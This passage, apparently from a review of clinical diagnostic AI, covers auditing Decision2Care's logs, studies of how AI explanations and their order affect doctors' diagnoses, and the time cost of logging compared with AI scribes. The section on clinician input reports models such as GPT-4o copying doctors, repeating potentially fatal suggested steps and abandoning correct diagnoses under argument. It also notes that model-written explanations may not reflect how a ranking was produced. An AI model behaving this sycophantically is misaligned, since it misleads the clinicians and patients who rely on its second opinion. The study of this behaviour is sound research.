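A separate program, the controller, applies fixed rules to the answers. In each round it takes the most probable action, which may be an examination, a blood test, a scan or the final diagnosis. It orders a specific blood test if its probability is at least 0.5. The result goes into the patient's record and the next round begins. At the end, the model chooses a diagnosis from the standard hospital coding system, working down from broad chapters to a specific code. The log stores every question, the patient's record at that point, the probabilities and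 the rule the controller applied.

The reviewer can therefore recalculate exactly how the probabilities led to each action. But the neural network that produced those probabilities from the patient's record is as opaque as any other, and re-runs are the main way to investigate how it did so.

The 546 emergency admissions in the test covered 12 diseases, and each system worked through every case five times.

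| System | Correct diagnoses | Median time per case | Cost of one run through all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision2Care | 86.5% | 2.2 seconds | $1.31 |
| MIRA-v2 with GPT-OSS-120B | 86.1% | 92.7 seconds | $20.50 |
| MIRA-v2 with GLM-5 | 89.9% | 92.4 seconds | $69.10 |
| MIRA-v2 with Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.7% | 100.1 seconds | $79.70 |

More than half of the gap between Decision2Care and the best agent came from cholecystitis, which Decision2Care often coded as gallstones without inflammation. Decision2Care's speed helps a reviewer, though. Removing 20 findings one at a time and running each version ten times takes 200 runs, which Decision2Care can finish in about seven minutes. With MIRA-v2 and Claude Sonnet 5, running them one after another would take more than five and a half hours.

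In the embolism case, the log contains two sets of numbers that a reviewer could easily confuse. The rise from 0.05 to 0.45 after the abdominal CT, and to 0.96 after the chest CT, comes from the differential, which was queried separately and did not guide the work-up. To see why the system ordered the chest scan, the reviewer has to look at the probability it gave each possible action at that point.

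The rise from 0.05 to 0.45 is also hard to explain from the probabilities alone. The CT report could have mentioned something at the base of the lungs, which an abdominal CT usually includes, or the scan could have made abdominal causes less likely and left embolism as the best alternative. Either would raise the probability of embolism. A reviewer could remove one sentence at a time from the stored report, rerun the model and see which removal brought the probability back down.

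Bao and colleagues tested whether the final diagnoses depended on particular results by removing one source of information from each completed record and asking for the diagnosis again.

| Information removed | Patients who had it | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CT reports | 303 | −24.4 points |
| Ultrasound reports | 146 | −16.4 points |
| Lipase and amylase | 152 | −9.9 points |
| Lipase and amylase, pancreatitis only | 37 | −54.1 points |

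The fall in pancreatitis amounts to about 20 of the 37 patients. Removing any other source did not change accuracy for that disease. This is reassuring, because doctors also rely on these two enzymes to diagnose pancreatitis. Across all diseases, removing the routine blood tests, examination or vital signs changed accuracy by 1.3 points or less. But the system did not repeat the work-up after each removal. Without the enzyme results, it might have ordered a scan and reached the same diagnosis, so this analysis shows what the diagnosis depended on once the other tests were complete.

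In one run through the 546 cases, Decision2Care made 71 wrong diagnoses. Its confidence was below 0.70 in 67 of them, low enough for the case to be passed to a clinician. In the other four, confidence had jumped from 0.23–0.47 to 0.72–0.85 when a single imaging report arrived. Removing that report corrected the diagnosis in three of the four. The exception was the pancreatitis case with the ultrasound report "compatible with acute cholecystitis".

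One of the three corrections did not clearly fix a mistake. The patient had a CT scan the day after gallbladder removal, and the report described a collection of blood. Decision2Care diagnosed bleeding in the abdomen, while the hospital had recorded cholecystitis, the reason for the operation. Removing the CT report made the system's answer match the hospital's code by hiding a real complication. The test correctly identified the report that drove the answer, but it could not show that the system had misread it.

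### How far the claim to auditability holds

The strongest part of the claim is that Decision2Care stores enough to repeat each decision and measure the effect of a change. We don't know whether this helps a hospital learn from errors, because only the developers have audited the log. They already knew the recorded diagnoses and closely examined only the four confident errors. The test also used old records, so the system could not always get the scans it requested. A report existed for 72% of its CT requests and 15% of its MRI requests.

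The task is easier than emergency care because every patient had one of only 12 diseases. The final diagnosis could be any code in the hospital system, but the differential recorded after each step covered only those 12 and "other". If a patient had a disease outside the 12, the differential could show "other" rising without naming the suspected disease. Accuracy ranged from 99.9% in appendicitis to 45.7% in pneumonia and 42.9% in subarachnoid haemorrhage, which only seven patients had. The probabilities are uncalibrated, so a rise from 0.45 to 0.96 shows the direction of a change more reliably than its size.

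The comparison with MIRA-v2 was slightly uneven. Decision2Care received the written history, which in 164 cases included details of what had happened in the emergency department. MIRA-v2 had to question a simulated patient, whose instructions restricted what it could disclose about that period. The advantage was probably small, because Decision2Care's accuracy barely changed when Bao and colleagues left out such cases in a related analysis.

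Jev belongs to TypeSafe AI, a company that benefits from a favourable result. The investigators report no specific funding and declare no financial tie to TypeSafe, although three of them hold shares in another company, Synagen. The results do not seem to depend on Jev. With the same controller and questions, two models that a hospital can run on its own hardware reached 85.9% and 87.2%. A model of this kind is better for auditing because the hospital controls which versions it keeps.

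### liteOdyssey's evidence trail

liteOdyssey, the system for rare diseases, gives a reviewer the written reasons that Decision2Care lacks. Its tools return evidence from public medical databases with the source attached. Nguyen and colleagues developed its written diagnostic procedure on 50 published cases. One model worked through the cases, another looked for the point where the reasoning had gone wrong, and clinicians decided which changes to accept.

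On 1,243 published cases, liteOdyssey put the correct disease first 59.3% of the time, compared with 26.5% for the same model without the procedure, tools or outside information. The gain was much smaller for 515 patients in the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US programme for people whom standard investigations had failed to diagnose. An adapted version scored 20.4% on these patients, compared with 16.7% for the baseline.

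A reviewer can check whether the system followed its own procedure. For example, if its confidence was low, the trace should contain a search for recently described diseases. The reviewer can also open the database entry behind each claim. Clinicians can fix a bad rule by rewriting a sentence, without retraining the model. Decision2Care offers nothing comparable, because it gives a low probability without an explanation that a doctor could dispute.

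But the log does not show which evidence led the system to rank a particular disease first. It records the software's tool calls, but a language model wrote the explanation linking them to the ranking, and that explanation may not reflect how the ranking was produced. The accuracy results show that the procedure and tools help on average, but not which evidence mattered for one patient. To find that out, the reviewer would have to remove a database result or a symptom, run the case again, and see whether the ranking changes.

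Bao and colleagues suggest that a generative model could propose candidate diagnoses and a decision model could score them. This would ease the restriction to a fixed list of diseases. If the generative model also supplied sources, a reviewer could check the evidence for each candidate and measure how much that evidence affected the ranking.

### Reviewing a missed diagnosis

A panel that has the log of a missed diagnosis could proceed as follows:

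1. Choose the moment of the decision and list what the system knew, what it lacked and what the clinician's screen showed. Leave out every later result. If possible, give this job to someone who doesn't yet know the final diagnosis.
2. Run the stored case ten times without changes, on the same model version. If the results do not resemble the original, find out what has changed. Until then, treat the log only as a record of what the system produced.
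3. Find the step at which the correct diagnosis lost the most ground, or the wrong one gained the most. Remove the information that arrived at that step and run the case ten more times.
4. Do the same for each finding that the system gave as a reason, and for labels and copied diagnoses that it did not mention. Remove related findings together as well as separately, and ignore changes no larger than those between the unchanged runs.
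5. Reword the suspect information without changing the facts. In the pancreatitis case, the panel could replace "compatible with acute cholecystitis" with a plain description of what the ultrasound showed.
6. If the hospital later obtained a missing result, add it. If the ranking then becomes correct, the main problem was probably the missing test. If it stays wrong, the system may be giving too much weight to something else.
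7. Write down the measured effect, such as "without the ultrasound report, mean confidence fell from 0.80 to 0.40", and try the same removal on similar patients before changing the system. Judge the clinician's decision separately, using the screen and the chart as they were at the time.

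## How seeing the AI's reasoning changes a clinician's diagnosis

A doctor's diagnosis can depend on how the AI's reasoning is displayed and on whether the doctor sees it before or after forming an opinion. A re-run test can't measure these effects because it tests only what drove the AI's diagnosis. Researchers have studied them by giving clinicians the same cases with different displays.

### The first trials of AI lists

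In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) gave 22 doctors at a Japanese university hospital 16 case histories that software had taken from real patients. Half of the doctors also received the software's list of ten possible diagnoses. Each doctor had two minutes per case and could write down up to three diagnoses. The researchers chose the cases so that the list contained the right diagnosis in exactly half of them.

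| Cases | Correct with the list | Correct without the list |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 57.4% | 56.3% |
| Right diagnosis on the list | 84.1% | 72.7% |
| Right diagnosis not on the list | 30.7% | 38.6% |

The list seems to have helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong, so the two effects cancelled out. But none of the differences was statistically significant, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 15 percentage points.

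The study also measured two kinds of error among the doctors who saw the list. An omission error meant leaving out a correct diagnosis that was on the list. This happened in 15.9% of the cases where the list contained one, but doctors without the list missed the same diagnoses more often, 27.3% of the time. A commission error meant writing only wrong diagnoses, all of them from the list. This happened in 14.8% of all cases. Interns made commission errors in 25.0% of cases and attending physicians in 9.4%.

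A second analysis of the trial, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021), measured how often the doctors' diagnoses matched the list. Among doctors who saw the list, 70.2% of diagnoses matched it, compared with 55.1% among doctors who didn't. The second group's diagnoses often matched because the doctors thought of the same diseases the software listed. Seeing the list therefore changed roughly 15% of the diagnoses. Its effect was smallest on the doctors' first choice and largest on their third, which suggests that many used it to fill the lower places. When the correct diagnosis was missing from the list, 56% of the doctors' diagnoses still matched the list.

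Most interns said they read the list straight after the case and then wrote their diagnoses, while most of the more senior doctors said they thought of their own diagnoses before checking the list. This difference may partly explain why interns made more commission errors, though the trial included only five interns.

### A ranked list against step-by-step reasoning

The 2021 software gave no reasons that a doctor could check. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the form of the explanation matters. The researchers gave the same 20 cases to 101 radiologists in the United States, for 2,020 assessments in total. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis in their own words. The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist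 to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output.

| What the radiologist saw | Radiologists | AI's first diagnosis right | Change in radiologists' accuracy, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | | |
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short reason | 30 | 65% | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
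| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Only the step-by-step reasoning clearly improved clinicians' diagnoses compared with no AI. It also outperformed the ranked list by 9.7 points (3.2 to 16.3). This weakens the case for showing doctors a ranked differential, even though that format is closest to how they learn to reason.

Spitzer and colleagues measured how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI. For the ranked list, the table includes only agreement with the first entry.

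| AI's diagnosis | AI's explanation | One diagnosis | Ranked list | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When the first entry on the list was wrong, radiologists who saw the list agreed with that entry 63–80% of the time, about twice as often as the other groups agreed with wrong advice. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five diseases makes the list look complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. They cite older research on fault trees (diagrams of the ways a machine could fail), in which people failed to notice missing branches.

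Their own figures give little support to another of their ideas, that step-by-step reasoning helped because radiologists could check it and catch mistakes. Radiologists accepted right diagnoses slightly more often when the explanation was wrong, although a wrong explanation should have made them more doubtful if they were checking it. They also followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning (30.4%) as with a single diagnosis and almost no explanation (30.6%).

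### Whether the format made the difference

In one of the cases, a 59-year-old woman had pain in an eye that had been blind for years, a mass behind it, and tumours in her liver and spine. The correct diagnosis was a melanoma that had started in the eye. GPT-4's step-by-step output used the long-standing blindness to reach that diagnosis, but its ranked list began with "metastatic carcinoma" and did not include melanoma. A radiologist who did better with the step-by-step output may have benefited from a better answer rather than a better format.

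The step-by-step output was right in 16 of the 20 cases, and the first entry of the list was right in 13. The gap between the two groups of radiologists was 9.7 points, or about two cases out of 20, so the step-by-step output's three extra right answers could account for all of it. In three cases the list had the right diagnosis in second place, and its last three entries were never correct.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the AI's format from the effect of its accuracy in two ways, and the results conflicted. When they kept only the cases in which the AI was equally right or equally wrong in every format, radiologists were correct 95.8% of the time with the list, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, and 77.6% without AI. But this comparison left out the cases where the AI's help made the most difference. When they modeled all the cases and adjusted for whether the AI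 was right, the odds of a correct answer were about 2.8 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the list. With only 20 cases, that model can't fully separate the effect of the format from the effect of the cases.

They also adjusted for differences between the radiologists, such as experience and computer skills. Step-by-step reasoning was then 15.1 points better than no AI, but according to the paper it was only 3.9 points better than the ranked list (−3.9 to 11.7), which was no longer statistically significant. The 3.9 points may be a mistake. The paper gives 7.0 points, with an identical confidence interval, for two different comparisons, and the 3.9 points could likewise be the list's lead over no AI. Step-by-step reasoning would then lead the list by 11.2 points after adjustment. The data are public, so repeating the calculation could settle this.

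The experiment is still useful because it is larger than most and used real specialists. It supports the modest conclusion that doctors tend to pick the first entry on a list even when the second is correct. The size of the effect may differ with other systems. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models make fewer mistakes, so doctors may be less likely to suspect the ones that remain. GPT-4 alone also did better than every group of radiologists in the experiment, so even the best display did not give them the full benefit of its accuracy.

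### Explanations for doctors and for lay people

A cleaner way to test explanations is to keep the AI's answer the same and change only what accompanies it. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did this with photographs of skin. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's DBMI, the lead author's department. An image-recognition model made the diagnosis, and participants saw it with one of four accompaniments: only the model's confidence, a heat map of the image regions that mattered, similar photographs, or a written explanation by GPT-4V. Because GPT-4V was explaining another model's answer, its text was not a faithful record of how that answer was produced.

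The 623 lay people judged whether a mark on the skin was a harmless mole or a melanoma. Each saw 12 images, and the AI was right on 10 of them. The AI raised their average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, but the effect depended heavily on whether the AI's answer was correct.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
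| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points. Written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. They raised accuracy overall because the AI was right five times out of six. If the effect on each image stayed the same, they would have lowered overall accuracy with an AI that was right less than about 61% of the time.

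In one case the AI misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma. Its written explanation included "the shape of one half does not match the other half", which is a real warning sign and was partly true of the mole. A lay reader could not know how much weight to give that sign. When the AI was wrong, written explanations also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

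The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph, without the patient's history. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and AI assistance raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Seeing the AI's diagnosis alone helped them most (25.8 points) and seeing the written explanation helped least (17.7 points), but this 8.1-point difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.268). Zewe reports for MIT News, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that clinicians performed best without an explanation, which is true only of the averages.

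Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy with any of the displays. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, since doctors can compare an explanation with what they already know. Another possible explanation is that the physicians were right only about one time in nine, so their scores would hardly have fallen even if they had copied every mistake. The 320 medical students who did the same task relied on the AI more than the physicians did, which supports the role of expertise. But it doesn't show that the physicians would resist wrong advice about diseases they usually diagnose correctly.

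Written explanations did help the physicians in one way, by making their confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. That could matter in practice, because doctors who can tell when they might be wrong can ask a colleague.

Xu and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that reasoning alone produced the 12.2-point difference in the radiology experiment. When every format gave the same answer, adding a written explanation did not measurably improve physicians' accuracy. The two groups are hard to compare because the radiologists were reading scans in their own specialty, while the primary care physicians were not dermatologists. Even so, a hospital should not assume that showing the AI's reasoning will help its doctors catch the AI's mistakes.

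### How far wrong advice can pull an expert

Other experiments have measured automation bias on tasks that doctors do well enough unaided for wrong advice to lower their accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several. In one, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Sánchez warns against applying these numbers to a hospital, because the AI was simulated, it was wrong far more often than a real product, and no patient depended on the ratings.

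AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a disease. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without it and 39% with it. A diagnostic list carries a similar risk when it omits the patient's disease. In such cases, the Japanese doctors were right less often with the list than without it, though the difference may have been due to chance. This risk is a practical reason to show the "other" entry on the screen as well as store it in the log.

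Training may not remove the effect. In another experiment, 44 physicians with 20 hours of training in using AI worked through six cases with advice from a language model. The half whose advice had serious errors planted in three cases reasoned less accurately than the rest. Every participant had the training, so the experiment can't show how much worse untrained doctors would have done.

When researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, it harmed their accuracy about equally whether the researchers said it came from an AI or a human expert. Hospitals already have to deal with misleading advice from confident colleagues, but an AI system can repeat the same mistake for every doctor who uses it.

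### Who should go first

Having doctors commit to an opinion before they see the AI's answer could keep them from leaning towards it, but the evidence for this is not clear-cut.

In an earlier trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), used the same cases to test whether a better way for doctors and GPT-4 to work together would help. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case separately from the doctor, then compare the two opinions in a table. For each disease, the table showed whether the doctor, the AI or both had suggested it and gave a short criticism.

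Some of the 70 doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The others answered first using ordinary resources such as Google, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. Two physicians graded the answers out of 19 for the list of diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

| Way of working | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 75% |
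| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |

The paper reports scores between 87% and 90% for the AI alone, depending on the section. Overall, scores did not differ significantly between doctors who saw the AI's answer first and those who saw it after giving their own. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). The trial had no separate group without AI, so the 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who later revised them, and some of their improvement may have come from taking a second look.

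Among the doctors who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's opinion, stayed the same in 83 and fell in 12. Almost all participants in both groups said the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence, so greater confidence does not show that the AI improved a particular diagnosis.

Xu and colleagues also varied whether participants saw the AI's output before or after making their own diagnosis, and they recommend that the doctor go first. They called participants "deferential" if they were right only on images that the AI got right. With written explanations, seeing the AI first raised the share of deferential physicians by 19 percentage points. This measure is weak because a doctor who would have missed the two or three images the AI got wrong anyway counts as deferential without having followed the AI. Final accuracy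 was about the same in both orders, though seeing the AI first led to worse results when the AI was wrong.

Research on older diagnostic software, cited by Spitzer and colleagues, also offers an argument for showing the AI's suggestions early. The software's suggestions helped doctors who had not yet formed a hypothesis but made little difference to those who had. Doctors who have already decided may accept only the suggestions that match their diagnosis.

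### When the doctor influences the AI

Having the doctor go first creates a second problem, because the AI may copy the doctor. Everett and colleagues told GPT-4 to ignore the doctor's answers when it made its own analysis, but the doctors had pasted those answers into the same conversation. In a sample of 29 cases where the doctor went first, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time, compared with 3% in 29 matching cases where the AI went first.

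*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) measures how a doctor's input affects AI recommendations across 21 versions and settings of eight models. The researchers gave each model 61 published cases, first alone and then with a doctor's list of diagnoses and next steps. The list was either an expert's or a plausible but misleading one that left out the right diagnosis. The researchers always told the models to reach their own conclusions.

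An expert's input raised the share of AI lists that contained the right diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of this gain came from copying, since the expert's list included the answer. Misleading input lowered the share by an average of 5.4 points, with large differences between models. GPT-4o's share fell by 29.8 points, while the share for Gemini 3 Pro with a high reasoning setting didn't fall.

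The misleading input also contained harmful next steps, which clinicians had graded by severity. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal ones at least once in 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11.1%. Keeping only the steps that a model suggested in more than half of its runs cut the average for potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%, but also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps.

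Adding a sentence in which the doctor admitted uncertainty made three newer models less likely to follow misleading input, and they still benefited from good input. The added sentence did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps.

The simulated doctor then argued with the AI. GPT-4o gave up a wrong diagnosis for the right one every time, but it also gave up a right one for a well-argued wrong one 97% of the time. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 accepted arguments for the right diagnosis only 26–28% of the time and arguments for a wrong one 6–7% of the time. GPT-4o's agreement with a doctor was therefore almost worthless as a second opinion. GPT-5's agreement was better evidence that the doctor was right, but a doctor who was right would struggle to correct it.

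Most of this evidence comes from simulated conversations, and some of the models are now old. But the researchers found the same pattern when they repeated part of the work with real doctors' answers from Everett and colleagues' trial. They conclude that doctors should get the AI's opinion before sharing their own with a model that tends to agree with them. This seems to contradict Xu and colleagues' advice that the doctor should go first, but a hospital can follow both. The software can run the model on the patient's record and hide the result until the doctor has entered a first opinion, so neither opinion influences the other.

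### Logging the clinician's first view

A diagnostic log that holds only the AI's ranking and the doctor's final diagnosis can't show whether the ranking influenced the diagnosis. In the Japanese trial, 70.2% of the doctors' diagnoses matched the AI's list. A monitoring team with only such a log might have mistaken this for the rate at which doctors followed the software, although most of the matches would have happened without it.

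Suppose the 45-year-old woman with chest pain turns out to have a pulmonary embolism. The table gives four invented versions of her log.

| Doctor's first view | AI's first entry | Doctor's final diagnosis | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle strain | Embolism | Embolism | The AI corrected the doctor |
| Embolism | Muscle strain | Muscle strain | The doctor gave up a right diagnosis for the AI's wrong one |
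| Muscle strain | Embolism | Muscle strain | The doctor rejected right advice |
| Muscle strain | Muscle strain | Muscle strain | Both made the same mistake independently |

Without the first column, the second and fourth rows look identical, but the hospital would need to respond to them differently. In the second case it should look at how the display presents the AI's answer, and in the fourth at what both the doctor and the AI overlooked. These explanations are only likely, because a new test result could also have changed the doctor's mind between the first view and the last.

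To make the comparison reliable, the software should store the AI's ranking before the AI receives any opinion from the doctor. It should then record the doctor's first view (with the time and a rough level of confidence), the time the display appeared, and the final diagnosis. MedLog has no field for a first view that the AI never received, so the hospital would have to store it as a separate event with the same run ID. If the doctor later shares that view with the AI, it belongs in the inputs field. A reviewer could then rerun the case without it to see whether the AI would still have agreed.

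Full independence between the AI and the clinician is hard to achieve because the patient's record often already contains a clinician's opinion, in a referral letter or a triage label. Removing every such phrase could remove useful facts, so it is better to keep the phrases and mark them as opinions in the log.

The software, not the language model, should also record who proposed each diagnosis. Everett and colleagues' comparison table showed this to the doctor during the case, but GPT-4 left the table out in 10% of the cases where the doctor had gone first. In another case, GPT-4 wrote that a patient had a fever when the temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), and corrected this only after a doctor objected. If the log had kept only the corrected version, a reviewer would not have known that the doctor had first seen a false statement.

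Asking doctors to write down a first view adds a step to every case and may make them more reluctant to change their minds. Harada and colleagues note that an initial diagnosis can lead a doctor to accept only the suggestions that confirm it. A doctor who expects managers to read the entry might also list six diseases to be safe, and the entry would then not show what they really thought. A hospital could therefore begin with a sample of patients, or with complaints such as chest pain where a missed diagnosis is most dangerous. One line naming the leading diagnosis and the one the doctor most wants to rule out would usually be enough.

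### Stored logs, missing facts and patients

No review panel in these experiments received a stored log, so the case for recording the first view rests on how clinicians responded to displays. Researchers could test this directly by giving some panels the log and others only the chart, then comparing how often each group found the cause of errors whose cause the researchers already knew.

The studies also didn't test lists of missing information on their own. Everett and colleagues' system suggested seven next steps for each case, and the doctors' scores for next steps and final diagnosis improved. But the doctors saw these suggestions together with the AI's diagnoses, and they had the full case description from the start. In practice, doctors have to gather the facts first, which is when a list of missing information should help most.

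The closest evidence on patients comes from cancer screening. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial in which more than 105,000 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard method of two radiologists per mammogram. The AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 by the standard method. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000). The trial did not measure deaths. Flagging a suspicious area on an image is also a much narrower task than ranking the possible causes of chest pain.

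Longer use might also change how well doctors diagnose without help, which an hour-long experiment can't detect. Experienced doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of those done without AI in the three months after. The mix of patients may have changed between the two periods, so the drop is only an early warning. Sánchez proposes that hospitals regularly check doctors' unaided performance and how often they disagree with the AI. A log would supply both figures from ordinary work if doctors entered their first views before seeing the AI's output.

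## What the log costs in time and attention

Asking a doctor for a first view before the AI's list appears adds one line per patient. A hospital could ask for much more, such as a signature on every list, and doctors already spend a large part of the day on records. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* estimates that clinicians spend up to half of a shift at computers, and up to half of that time on documentation. In *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, Heilmeyer, Lyssenko and colleagues (2026) also start from up to half of working time, but attribute only about a quarter of that time to documentation. In an eight-hour shift, documentation would take up to two hours by the first estimate and about one by the second.

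### Writing, reading and correcting

A log takes time and attention to write, read, and correct. When software writes it, the clinician spends almost none on the writing. How much reading and correcting the clinician does depends on what the hospital requires. It might require nothing (silent automatic logging), a review of the cases the software flags as doubtful, or a signature on every log.

| Arrangement | Writing | Reading | Correcting |
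|---|---|---|---|
| Silent automatic logging | Software | Reviewers, later, for the cases they choose | Reviewers, later |
| Review of flagged cases | Software | The clinician, for flagged cases | The clinician, for flagged cases |
| Sign-off on every list | Software | The clinician, for every patient | The clinician, for every patient |

Under silent logging, a doctor may still read a short list on the screen, but that is part of making the diagnosis, and the doctor can skip it. The work of checking the log moves to people outside the consultation, who can't check much of it. If 100 doctors each see 20 patients a day, the system stores 2,000 lists, which would take one person 29 hours to read at the reading speed used below.

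Silent logging also lets mistakes last longer. A doctor who has just seen the patient can correct a misheard word in seconds, but a reviewer six months later may not be able to tell that anything is wrong. This is the best argument for involving the clinician in at least some cases.

### A day with 20 patients

The ranked lists in the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues gave five diagnoses with a short reason for each and averaged 209 words. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, a study from St Vincent's Hospital in Melbourne, puts the time to read 44,589 words of AI text at 3.1 hours, or about 240 words a minute. At that speed, one list takes 52 seconds to read and 20 lists take just over 17 minutes.

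Corrections take additional time. Suppose that one list in four needs a correction and that each correction takes two minutes. Suppose also that the software flags one list in ten, and that half of the flagged lists need correcting because the software flags doubtful ones.

| Arrangement | Reading | Correcting | Total for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent automatic logging | None | None | None |
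| Review of flagged cases | 2 lists, 1 min 45 s | 1 list, 2 min | Under 4 minutes |
| Sign-off on every list | 20 lists, 17 min 25 s | 5 lists, 10 min | About 27 minutes |

Without software, the doctor would also have to write the lists. Heilmeyer and colleagues studied junior doctors in a German eye clinic, who wrote about 40 words a minute before they had AI help. At that rate, a 209-word list would take over five minutes, and 20 lists would take about an hour and three quarters.

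The 17 minutes of reading doesn't include checking the lists. A doctor who spent two minutes comparing each list with the patient's record would need 40 minutes a day. Shorter text would reduce the reading time. The output that gave radiologists a single diagnosis averaged 63 words, which takes 16 seconds to read, or about five minutes for 20 patients.

Reading only the flagged lists saves most of this time but misses some errors. Suppose a doctor receives 100 lists in a five-day week, five of them contain a serious mistake, and the ten flagged lists include four of those five. Reading the flagged lists takes about 9 minutes a week, while reading all 100 takes 87. Looking for the fifth mistake means another 78 minutes of reading, and the doctor could still miss it.

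How well flags work depends on how well the system's confidence predicts whether its diagnosis is right. Decision2Care's confidence threshold, for example, would have flagged all but four of its 71 wrong diagnoses. A hospital that relies on flags should also have someone read a small random sample of unflagged lists to estimate how many mistakes the flags miss.

### What AI scribes save

The closest comparison that has been measured is the AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the chart note for the clinician to check and sign. The comparison is imperfect because a scribe drafts a note that the doctor had to write anyway, while a full written differential for every patient is usually an extra document. Doctors can also check a scribe's draft against a conversation they have just had, but to check a differential they have to think through the diagnosis.

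Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use Nabla, or work as usual without either scribe. Over two months, time per note fell by 9.5% with Nabla compared with the control group. With DAX it fell by 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance.

According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, Nabla users spent an average of 41 seconds less on each note than before, while the control group spent 18 seconds less. The difference is 23 seconds per note, or about 8 minutes for 20 patients. The physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits, so if the whole saving came from those visits, it was about 78 seconds in each.

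The control group also improved, so studies without a control group may overstate the time saved. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* reports a similar pattern among 3,442 physicians. Time per note fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes for scribe users and from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes for non-users in the same setting, so more than half of the scribe users' apparent saving would probably have happened without the scribe.

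A second randomized trial, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), found a larger effect. In Wisconsin, 66 clinicians received a scribe in three waves and used it for a median of 71% of their notes. Time in notes fell by about 20 minutes (0.34 hours) per eight-hour day. Work outside normal hours also seemed to fall, but the effect was no longer significant without the most extreme 3% of observations.

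Larger studies without random assignment give similar figures. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes a comparison of more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians at five US institutions. The users spent 16 minutes less a day on documentation but only 13 minutes less in the record system overall, so they may have spent a few of the saved minutes on other work in the record. The difference could also be due to chance, because the ranges in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* overlap (13.7–18.3 minutes for documentation and 9.1–17.7 for the whole system). In emergency care, *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found a saving of 72.6 seconds per patient.

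| Study | Random assignment | Time saved on notes per day |
|---|---|---|
| Lukac and colleagues, Nabla | Yes | About 8 minutes for 20 patients |
| Lukac and colleagues, DAX | Yes | No clear saving |
| Afshar and Baumann | Yes | About 20 minutes |
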